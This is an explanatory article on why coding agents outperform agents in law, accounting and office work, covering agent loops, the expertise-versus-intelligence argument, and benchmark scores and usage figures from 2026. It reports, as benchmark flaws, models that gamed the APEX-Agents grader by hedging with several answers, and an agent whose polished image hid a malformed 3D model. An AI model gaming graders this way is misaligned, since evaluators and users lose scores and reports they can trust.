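# Why coding agents outperform agents in other fields: intelligence versus expertise

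## The argument that agents lack expertise, not intelligence

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to predict text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop, where it repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool and reads the result. Coding agents, which write and run code and commands in a file system, were the first to come into heavy everyday use, starting in early 2025. Agents for accounting, law, design and general office work lagged behind, although they improved greatly on many benchmarks during 2026. One explanation is that the models already reason well enough but lack expertise in those fields. Two engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued this in a short conference talk in November 2025. The idea behind this explanation is much older, and there are several competing explanations.

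### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (such as a command line or web search) and facts about the machine, such as the current folder. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

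Anthropic documents the same loop for its own coding agent, Claude Code, using a small example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. These tests are short programs that run part of the code on a known input and compare the output with the right answer.

1. The model asks for the command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
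2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file that holds the tests. The harness returns the contents of both.
3. The model asks for an edit to auth.ts and then for the tests again. This time all three pass.
4. The model replies with text only, reporting the fix, and the loop ends.

If one test had still failed, its error message would have gone into the prompt like any other output, and the model would have tried again using it. Larger jobs can chain dozens of calls this way.

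Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups the steps into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), which compared coding agents on the same tasks, found that agents succeeded more consistently when they gathered context before editing and did more checking.

The loop is not specific to programming, and an agent could just as well use it to read a ledger, run a calculation and write a spreadsheet. But the model retains nothing between calls. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, and when the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. An agent can therefore use only what the model learned in training and what reaches the prompt during the job, either because someone put it there or because the agent found it with a tool. If a company's accounting rule is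 in neither place, the agent cannot apply it, and it still won't be able to next month unless someone writes the rule down.

### General ability and expertise

In this argument, intelligence means the general ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Expertise means the facts, procedures, conventions and judgement that let a practitioner do a particular kind of work reliably.

Suppose a company pays $12,000 on 1 October for a year's insurance and closes its books on 31 December. A clever person with no training could use general ability to work out that three months of cover have passed, so only $3,000 of the payment belongs to this year. An accountant does not need to work this out, and also knows that the other $9,000 goes on the balance sheet as a prepaid expense.

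The accountant also has procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to carry out a task rather than knowing facts about it. The accountant knows how to search the payments near the year end for invoices that run past it, post the adjusting entry and schedule the monthly charges for the following year. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that nobody can define "knowing how" in terms of "knowing that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* presents his reason as a regress: if every intelligent act required an intelligent act of theorising before it, nobody could ever begin. Philosophers still dispute how to reconstruct the argument, but it raises the question of whether a skill can be handed over as a document, because the reader must already know how to apply what it says.

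Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully put into words. The accountant may feel that the insurance figure is too low for a company of that size without being able to say why. Organisational knowledge is what only people inside one firm or team know. For example, the company may charge anything under $5,000 straight to expenses, except at one subsidiary where the auditors objected years ago. These kinds of knowledge overlap, since the $5,000 rule may be written in a manual or remembered only by the finance director.

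### Zhang and Murag's argument

Barry Zhang and Mahesh Murag work on Agent Skills, which are folders of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent opens when a task needs them. Zhang and Murag (2025) begin *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead* by explaining that Anthropic had expected agents for different fields to look very different, each with its own tools and supporting software. After building Claude Code, the company found that the underlying agent was more general than it had thought.

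Zhang's example was a financial report. An agent can use code to fetch the data from an online service, organise it in files, analyse it in Python and write up the findings. The harness can be very simple, with just a file system and bash, a program that runs typed commands. A month before the talk, Willison (2025) quoted a shorter version of the same history from Zhang, who said that Skills came out of a prototype meant to show that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent.

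A general agent still lacked expertise, which Zhang illustrated by asking whether you would want Murag, as a mathematical genius with an IQ of 300, or Zhang himself, as an experienced tax professional, to do your taxes. Zhang would pick the tax professional every time, because he wanted consistent execution and did not want the genius working out the 2025 tax code from first principles. According to the talk, as transcribed in Ivers's *Anthropic: Stop Building Agents, Build Skills Instead*, agents today are like the genius. They often lack important context at the start of a job, do not absorb a user's expertise very well, and do not learn over time. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026), a written version from January, describes the tax professional as having done thousands of returns and concludes that "general capability isn't the same as expertise".

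The genius could probably produce a correct tax return eventually, but it would take a long time, and the genius might make mistakes that an experienced person would not. The comparison fits language models only loosely. Tax statutes and official guidance are public, so a model has probably read far more of them than the imagined genius has. It more likely lacks practical knowledge, such as which documents to ask for or what a tax office tends to query.

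Of the three complaints, only missing context is a lack of knowledge. The other two, failing to absorb expertise and failing to improve with repetition, are weaknesses in learning, and an employer who saw them in a new recruit might not attribute them to inexperience.

The conference's own summary of Zhang and Murag's talk calls the claim architectural rather than quantitative, and notes the absence of measured gains or comparative evaluations. The speakers instead described adoption. Developers had produced thousands of skills in the five weeks since the launch, Fortune 100 companies were using them to record internal practices, and people in finance, recruiting, accounting and legal departments had begun writing their own. Murag called this last fact early validation. It is evidence that people find the format worth their time, but not that the agents then do better work, and the speakers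 were promoting something they had built. Anthropic's article lists skills for finance and the life sciences, also without before-and-after scores, and measurements came only later.

### Why programming would be the exception

The talk also doesn't explain why agents succeeded at programming first. If agents lack expertise in general, coding agents should lack it too. Vivek Haldar offers an answer in the essay *Coding Agents Are Outliers*.

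Haldar argues that programmers have put nearly their whole trade on the internet, including code, tutorials, code reviews, debugging advice and post-mortems, which are written reports on what went wrong when a system failed. Training on all this teaches a model programmers' working habits, like running the tests after an edit, as well as their code. Haldar says other technical fields, such as materials science, drug discovery, energy and manufacturing, have very little public writing about what professionals do from day to day.

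Haldar writes that most of the knowledge needed for effective work outside programming "isn't written down anywhere, public or not". It stays in the heads of experts, who notice subtle patterns and remember similar cases but often cannot explain what they are doing. Companies that sell an agent for lawyers or accountants must therefore either be experts themselves or sit with experts for a long time and write down what they learn.

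That is a strong claim, and Haldar gives no count to support it. Accounting and law rely on written standards, statutes, manuals and precedents. It looks safer to say that much of the knowledge is either unwritten or held in client files, working papers and email that model developers cannot read. A model developer can buy private documents, or a client can open them to the agent, but neither works for unwritten knowledge. Programming also involves some unwritten knowledge. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes knowledge that programmers pick up only through long work on a project and that none of the project's files record.

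Haldar presents unwritten knowledge as the real reason coding agents are outliers, but also credits the quick, clear feedback that code gives and, "most importantly", the fact that the people who build the models are programmers who use them. Even if all of this is right, the essay doesn't show how much of the gap comes from missing expertise.

### The argument in steps

Together the talk and the essay suggest an argument that neither sets out in full.

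1. Current models have enough general ability for the reasoning that most professional tasks demand. (Empirical.)
2. Doing those tasks reliably also takes expertise, and an agent cannot cheaply make up for its absence by reasoning harder during the job. (The first half follows from the definition of expertise; the second half is empirical.)
3. An agent has only the knowledge that training left in its model or that reaches its prompt. (A fact about how agents work, which nobody disputes.)
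4. The expertise of programming is mostly public text, so training supplied it. The expertise of other fields is mostly unwritten or private, so training did not. (Empirical.)
5. No other difference between programming and those fields accounts for most of the gap. (Empirical.)

Therefore agents do worse outside programming mainly because they lack expertise, and supplying it would close most of the gap.

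Zhang and Murag advise writing procedures down instead of building a new agent for each field. That advice depends only on the first three premises and the assumption that people can write the procedures down, while the comparison with programming depends on all five premises. Premise 5 has the least support, since Zhang and Murag do not discuss it in the talk and Haldar comes close to denying it.

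Premise 1 can also be challenged. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (April 2026) tested coding agents in simulated business settings and concluded that they did not yet generalise to complex business workflows. Among other things, they still had to learn to reason reliably across "unmapped business domains".

### Older versions of the argument

Michael Polanyi gave the classic reason to doubt the assumption that people can write their procedures down. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observes that we know some things we cannot tell. A cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or the wrong idea, and still ride. Polanyi argues that a skilled person relies on many small particulars to attend to the whole, and cannot turn to the particulars without spoiling the performance. Medical diagnosis works the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless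 until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside.

Polanyi thought such knowledge could be studied in part. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but they are always incomplete because the learner must also discover the knack of coordinating those acts. A teacher's instructions succeed only as far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill in what they leave out. Written instructions for agents will always have gaps too, but a capable reader can fill some of them, and a language model can interpret instructions far better than any program could in 1962.

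Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, held a similar view of experts but was more hopeful that their knowledge could be extracted. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but that a second person can uncover this private knowledge by working carefully with the expert through many specific problems. The result was an expert system, a program that reasons from practitioners' rules.

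One such program, PUFF, diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. It used 55 if-then rules that no medical textbook of the time recorded. Engineers derived them from 100 chosen cases and less than 50 hours of work with one physiologist. On 150 further cases, the program and the physiologist agreed about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly a match was defined. Feigenbaum concluded that "our agents must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor." He also repeated his group's earlier observation that expertise hardly transfers between specialities. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist, and by the same reasoning we should not expect an agent that programs well to be good at accounting.

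Ten years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, turned this into what they called the knowledge principle, which holds that a system is highly competent primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use. Their main example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from instrument readings. For the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone leave 42,867,912 possible structures. Knowledge of how many bonds each atom can form reduces that to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum, which records the weights of a molecule's fragments, reduce it to 1,284,792. First principles of chemistry reduce it only slightly, to 1,074,648, but practitioners' rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, another laboratory measurement, then eliminate all but one candidate.

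They also estimated that, for many useful tasks, a program would need 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to match a competent practitioner, and that each further rule would help less. If anything similar holds for agents, a fairly short document could supply much of the expertise they need. With a language model replacing the simple reasoning engine, the 1980s design would be close to the one Zhang and Murag recommend.

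Expert systems nonetheless struggled, and *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) named two causes. The systems were brittle when faced with problems their builders had not foreseen, and putting knowledge into them was laborious, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from the project behind the medical program MYCIN, defines knowledge acquisition as the transfer of problem-solving expertise from a source, such as a human expert or a textbook, into a program, with some transformation on the way.

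Lenat and Feigenbaum illustrated brittleness with a skin-disease program that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Their remedy was to give programs a vast stock of general knowledge to fall back on and draw analogies from. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, has since supplied much of that knowledge. It can't supply knowledge that was never written down, so the old bottleneck remains for tacit and organisational knowledge.

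*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates intelligence from skill. Skill is how well a system does a given task. Intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, after accounting for its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it was to generalise from that experience to the tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. These controls matter because a developer can give a system any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. We can infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because that person had to learn the game using general ability, but we can't infer the same about a chess program.

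This distinction supports the argument in part, by making it plausible that coding agents lead because of skill learned from an enormous supply of code. But then their success at coding is weak evidence for premise 1, that the models reason well enough for everything else.

The argument also depends on what "intelligence" means. Chollet defines it as skill-acquisition efficiency, and by that definition Zhang's complaint that agents do not absorb expertise or learn over time is a complaint about their intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, though it accepts efficiency as one manifestation of it. Chollet did not present his definition as the only valid one either. If intelligence means only reasoning through an unfamiliar problem, the claim that agents lack expertise,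 not intelligence, can still stand, but then neither term covers the ability to learn from experience.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

Four other explanations compete with missing expertise.

- Training effort: developers have put more data and more practice on realistic tasks into coding than into other work, and the models are better at what they have practised.
- Automatic feedback: software comes with verifiers, meaning tests or programs that decide whether a piece of work is correct, so a coding agent can discover its own mistakes, as Zhang pointed out in an earlier talk that AI Engineer's *Barry Zhang* summarises.
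- Ease of acting through text: a coding agent types commands, whereas much office work happens on screens, where an agent may receive a screenshot without the dimensions it needs to click accurately.
- General ability after all: the models do not yet reason well enough for less familiar work, and stronger ones will improve everywhere without special help, a view that gains some support from the finding in *Beyond Resolution Rates* that the model matters more than the framework around it.

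The explanations imply different results when an agent gets more knowledge in its prompt, a better verifier, or a stronger model in the same harness. None of these changes perfectly isolates one cause. A verifier that checks a company's own rules also gives the agent information about those rules, and a stronger model usually has more training data as well as better reasoning.

| Explanation | More knowledge | A better verifier | A stronger model |
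|---|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | Large gain with the same model | Small gain: the agent finds out that the work is wrong but not what the convention is | Small gain, unless training also covered the missing knowledge |
| Training effort | Some gain, but less than practice on the field's own tasks would bring | Small gain during a job; large gain if developers use the verifier in training | Gain mainly in the fields that the new training covered |
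| Automatic feedback | Small gain | Large gain | Gain in most fields, with a gap remaining wherever no verifier exists |
| Ease of acting through text | Small gain: the agent knows what to do and still cannot do it | Small gain: failures become visible but continue | Gain only if the model also reads and operates screens better |
| General ability | Small gain, because the agent misapplies what it reads | Some gain from repeated attempts | Large gain across fields, with no added knowledge |

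## How large the gap is between coding and other work

In mid-November 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, was 98.2%. The best score on Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks, was 27.4%, and the best score on ProgramBench, another coding test, was only 20.0%. A score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a method for grading them, depends on the tasks and the grading as well as on the field. The 71-point difference between SWE-bench Verified and Harvey LAB is therefore not a reliable measure of how far other work lags behind coding.

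### Leading scores in November 2026

The scores in the table come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, which covers the company's own benchmarks, others it built with partners, and popular ones it runs itself. Mercor sells training data and uses the same page to offer developers more than 50,000 expert-written tasks, so it has an interest in showing where models are weak.

| Benchmark | Field | Best score | Best model | What a task is and how it is graded |
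|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Coding | 98.2% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Fix one of 500 reported problems in popular Python projects, which takes a person minutes to hours; automated tests decide |
| GDPval | 44 occupations | 88.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Produce a report, spreadsheet or similar file, about 7 hours of work; in OpenAI's original design, experts compare it with a professional's version |
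| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 84.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon | Answer a question or make a file using a folder of mixed project documents, 1 to 2 hours of work; a language model checks the result against a list of required facts |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting | 71.5% | Gemini 4 Argon | Complete one of 100 jobs using accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support | 59.8% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Handle a customer's request under rules spread over 700 policy documents; the outcome in the bank's systems decides |
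| FrontierCode | Coding | 54.6% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Write one of 150 changes to open-source projects; the change must be fit to merge, which includes its tests, scope and conventions |
| Physical-Engineering's Last Exam | Mechanical, electrical, civil and structural engineering | 48.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Turn a full project folder and the governing codes into documents that a licensed reviewer would sign off |
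| Harvey LAB | Law | 27.4% | Gemini 4 Argon | Complete one of 1,749 tasks written by attorneys; the grade is for the finished memo, marked-up contract or similar |
| ProgramBench | Coding | 20.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Rebuild a whole program, given only the program and its documentation; tests compare its behaviour with the original's |

Coding benchmarks appear at the top, in the middle and at the bottom of the table, and Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score on all three. Its coding scores span a range of 78 points, compared with 61 points for scores in the other fields.

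Scores also fall when the tasks are new. Mercor has written extra tasks in the style of several public benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 drops from 88.3% to 75.8% on the new GDPval tasks, and from 83.5% to 47.5% on the new tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The slightly older Claude Fable 5 drops from 95.9% to 78.7% on the new tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Developers may have trained their models on material close to the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may be harder. Either way, the public scores overstate the ability of coding agents at least as much as that of other agents.

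### How fast the other fields improved

Scores have risen fastest on APEX-Agents. *APEX-Agents* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in January, reported a best score of 24.0%. The best score was 30% in February, 68.6% in September and 84.2% in mid-November. Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the benchmark's 480 tasks. In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European privacy law, and its folder of files includes some about an unrelated client and about privacy laws from elsewhere.

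These numbers do not form a single series because Mercor changed the benchmark. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen et al., 2026) explains that Mercor found in early July that models were raising their scores by hedging. The grader checked only whether the right fact appeared somewhere in the response, so a model could give several answers and pass if any of them was correct. For example, a banker doing a valuation would normally choose either the median or the mean, but a model could submit both.

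Mercor removed the affected scores and rebuilt the test. It kept 80 tasks for each of the three professions and had experts check that every task had one correct answer, which the agent could find in the files. It also tuned a new judge, again a language model, to give zero for any hedged item. Some older models lost more than 20 points under the new rule, even though their instructions included a warning about it, while most of the newest models lost none. Hedging is harder in software tests, because a function has to return one value when a test calls it.

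Bennett and colleagues report that the clearer tasks also raised scores overall, so some of the rise from 24.0% to 84.2% reflects an easier test. The easier test presumably doesn't explain the 16 points gained between September and November, since Mercor had already made the changes by then.

A score for single attempts also doesn't show how often an agent fails a task that it can sometimes do. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent agent in September, and it solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. That figure comes closer than the headline scores to measuring the consistent execution that Zhang wanted from a tax professional. Agents were inconsistent partly because they searched the project's emails, where the firm's preferred method was written down, in some runs but not in others. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, although their scores rose significantly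 when they did.

Freelance design and media work started from a much lower level. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that clients on the freelance platform Upwork had paid for, such as making a 3D model and animations of a pair of earbuds. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, in summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model. That figure covers only the 218 projects that the evaluators could run before the US government restricted access to the model.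 If the model had failed all the others, the rate would have been 14.6%.

Part of this rise may come from better harnesses. The early runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software installed. The newer runs had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised the first agent's work until it improved. The Center for AI Safety still judged that none of the three Fable 5 projects it displayed (an engagement ring, an animated advertisement and a bathroom plan) would pass as finished work.

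### One benchmark across 55 fields

Comparing fields is easier when the same people build all the tasks by the same rules. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., June 2026) attempts this. More than 250 practitioners contributed projects they had already completed, usually over days or weeks, in 55 fields from accounting to brain imaging. The agent works on a virtual computer with the profession's own software, and a script usually compares the result with a reference answer the agent cannot see.

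The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*. No combination passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 in Codex had passed 82% of Terminal-Bench, but it passed only 23.3% of the *Agents' Last Exam* tasks that an agent can attempt from a command line, so having the right kind of interface was not enough.

Sun and colleagues also compared fields, using average scores that include partial credit. Both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, scoring roughly 55 to 85%. They scored about 50 to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. This is some evidence of a gap in June, since computational mathematics is close to programming and the professions scored lower. But agriculture does not fit that pattern unless its tasks were mostly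 data analysis. The public set also has fewer than three tasks per field on average, so a few unusually hard tasks could lower a field's average substantially.

They then sorted the failures of one combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In about three quarters of cases the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, and in the rest it had carried out a sound plan badly. The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge, which is close to what Zhang and Murag claim. The classification doesn't quite establish this, because an agent with plenty of knowledge but poor reasoning would also make the first kind of mistake.

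Scores on this benchmark also rose in the second half of the year. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 38.2% on an earlier public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, which had 147 tasks. Its successor, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has 122 tasks, and by 23 November Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 45.9%. Some models appear on both lists. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 38.2% on the old set to 43.4% on the new one, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 34.2% to 42.6%. Because these models scored higher on the new set, the fairest comparison with the paper's 24.0% is the 38.2% from the old set. The new set is weak evidence about law because it contains only two legal tasks.

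### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

The difference between an agent's SWE-bench and Harvey LAB scores reflects at least three things besides its ability in each field.

Benchmark scores for different jobs depend partly on how the tasks were chosen. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index for the research group Epoch AI. It reports that APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder, and that it is unclear how far this made them unrepresentative of real work. GDPval applied a basic filter for complexity, for example that a task should seem to need substantially more than five minutes. An agent equally good at two jobs would score lower on the one whose test had been deliberately made harder.

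Scores vary widely between benchmarks even within one field. Gemini 4 Argon scores 46.0% on Snorkel AI's legal benchmark and 27.4% on Harvey LAB. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 98.2% of SWE-bench Verified but 16.6% of SWE-bench CLI, a Snorkel benchmark that also consists of changes to open-source code. Comparing SWE-bench Verified with Harvey LAB would suggest that agents are 71 points better at coding than at law, while comparing SWE-bench CLI with Snorkel's legal benchmark would suggest that they are 29 points worse.

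SWE-bench Verified and GDPval scores also measure different things. On SWE-bench Verified, 100% means that every fix passed its tests. In GDPval's original design, experts compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons the agent wins or ties. If the two were equally good and the experts never declared a tie, the agent would score about 50%. A score of 88.3% would mean that experts judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's in 88.3% of comparisons, not that 88.3% of its work was free of errors.

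The size of grading errors also varies between benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while humans had given them 6.25% and 8.33%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still poor at using 3D software. The APEX-Agents judge probably makes smaller errors because it checks a list of facts, which is much easier. SWE-bench does not depend on a judge's opinion.

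Another limitation of all three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed is that the agent receives one set of instructions and cannot ask questions. The tasks are also cut off from the company's general policies, processes and strategy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent only the information it needs, while APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files to sort through. Most of what the previous section called organisational knowledge is therefore either supplied in the prompt or not needed. A high score on GDPval shows that an agent can do clearly described office work, which supports the claim that the models are intelligent enough for it, but it doesn't show that the agent would cope in a firm where nobody had described the task.

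Brand and Burnham expected that agents with very high scores on these benchmarks would change jobs without replacing the people who do them. Workers would spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them, as programmers already did.

### Task length as a common unit

Percentage scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but hours of human work might serve as a common unit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human professional needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated it for a range of existing benchmarks.

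The method assumes that the odds of failure grow by a constant factor whenever the length of the task doubles. On METR's software tasks, the factor was about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then complete 50% of 100-minute tasks, 35% of 200-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks. If we know how long a benchmark's tasks take people, we can estimate a model's horizon from its overall score. This accounts for task length, so a field doesn't look worse just because its benchmark has longer tasks.

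In the first half of 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs. Horizons in computer use were growing at a similar rate to those in the other fields, but were about two years behind.

This comparison is fairer than subtracting percentages, but the gap METR found is between working with text and working with screens, not between coding and the professions. None of the benchmarks tested accounting, law or consulting, and METR noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were mostly unrepresented. Many of the human times were also estimates, and METR warned that individual results were noisy.

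Time horizons can't simply be extended to other work, because they make sense only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index and found that agents' success did not fall as human time rose. If anything, it rose slightly. Agents failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly, but took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's current page on the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still draws mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary greatly across fields. It also compares the horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do, rather than someone who already knows the organisation.

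### The gap in use

People may use agents mainly for programming, whatever else agents can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls from its public API, the service that other companies use to build products on Claude. In February 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of these calls. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each made up a few per cent at most. The software figure overstates software's share of tasks, because Anthropic counted every call and a coding agent makes many calls in a row as it edits files and reruns tests.

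Counting by occupation gives a lower but still disproportionate figure. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), computer and mathematical work made up roughly 30% of Claude usage, more than seven times those occupations' 4% share of US jobs.

The size of the gap also depends on the product. Anthropic sells a separate agent for office work called Claude Cowork. About half of a sample of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026 were business operations or writing, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*. Software development was a small share, which Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* attributes to developers using Claude Code instead. So by mid-2026 people were giving agents a good deal of office work, though it was usually routine, such as reports, checklists and slides.

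OpenAI's figures for Codex show the same imbalance, but it was shrinking quickly. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in early June 2026. About 20% were knowledge workers other than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that weekly use in companies had grown 108-fold since February among legal staff and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering.

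Those multiples start from a very small base. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the shares of people's AI output that came from Codex and from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. At companies outside OpenAI in June, the average engineer got 26.8% of that output from Codex, while the average legal worker got 1.9%. Software-related tasks also made up the largest share of Codex use in every group studied, including OpenAI's own staff.

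In January, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. Johnston and colleagues argue that if use depended only on what the models could do, it would look similar wherever the same model was available. OpenAI had held training sessions, put no limit on use and encouraged staff to share what worked, while most other firms had done less. OpenAI's employees have unusual reasons to use their own company's product, and a large volume of output doesn't mean the work was good. Still, the speed of the change suggests that habits, permissions and access to files explain much of the gap in use, and that it is weak evidence against an agent's ability to do legal work if lawyers don't use it.

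### Which gap remains

As of late November 2026, agents no longer scored badly on everything except coding. On office tasks that took a few hours, the best agents did as well as on many coding benchmarks, and better than on the hardest ones, if they had the necessary information. In the summer, they were still far behind professionals on most design and media projects. Their results in law depended heavily on the benchmark.

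The gap in use was still wide in the middle of the year, though it was closing. Coding agents may also outperform agents doing work that depends on a firm's unwritten rules and history, where a gap is most likely if the argument about expertise is right. The benchmarks can't show whether that gap exists because they mostly leave out such work.

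## What models learn about each field in training

Users rarely need to tell a coding agent to rerun the tests after an edit, or to check how a project names its functions before adding a new one. The agent's model learned these habits in training. Pretraining comes first and uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Many AI developers then add midtraining, which continues the same process on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples of the work. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is adjusted to favour the kinds of attempts that score well. Programming has had an advantage at each stage, partly because programmers do much of their work in public and partly because AI developers chose to concentrate on it.

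### The public record of programming

Much of the world's open-source software is on GitHub, a website that stores software projects. Someone reports a bug in a post called an issue. A programmer changes the code in steps called commits, each with a short explanation, and submits them as a pull request. Other programmers comment, the programmer revises the change, and someone in charge of the project accepts or rejects it. GitHub keeps all of this, so a model can read the bug report, the attempted fixes, the reviewers' comments and the accepted solution in order.

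Model developers collect these records deliberately. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes the midtraining of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The researchers gathered 12.1 million accepted pull requests, with the related issues and review discussions where available. Issues and pull requests made up 41% of the midtraining text, and whole projects another 20%. A further 3% showed how files changed from one commit to the next. The researchers also added logs from building and testing software, because pull requests don't include the computer's output.

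*Kimi-Dev* (2025) points out that a series of commits resembles an agent's work. The commit message gives the reasoning and the code change is the action, so training on many such pairs exposes a model to something like an agent's loop before it is used as an agent.

According to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a commit history shows which files a programmer changed but not how the programmer found them, what else they read first, or how test results affected later revisions. The researchers tried to fill this gap by rebuilding about 10 million pull requests as sequences that start with the issue and the contents of the relevant files, then give the edits in order. They also used a language model to rewrite uninformative commit messages such as "fix".

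They also recorded everything an existing agent did while attempting tasks taken from real pull requests. They trained one model on these recordings, or traces, and another on the traces plus the rebuilt Python pull requests. Without any fine-tuning, the first solved 47.1% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 54.8%. That suggests the record of human work in the pull requests adds knowledge that the traces lack, although the second model also trained on about ten times as much text.

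The benefit was much smaller after fine-tuning on successful traces, with the full set of pull requests raising the score only from 56.6% to 58.2%. Singhal and colleagues found something similar with a smaller model. Midtraining on human records alone raised its score after fine-tuning from 59.7% to 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified, while a mixture that included agent traces raised it to 63.5%.

Coding agents learned much of their skill by imitating earlier agents, not just by reading GitHub. But those earlier agents often practised on problems from GitHub, and the models in both experiments had already read a great deal of code in pretraining. The experiments therefore measure the value of reading more code, which may be far less than the value of having read any at all.

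### How much of the training text is code

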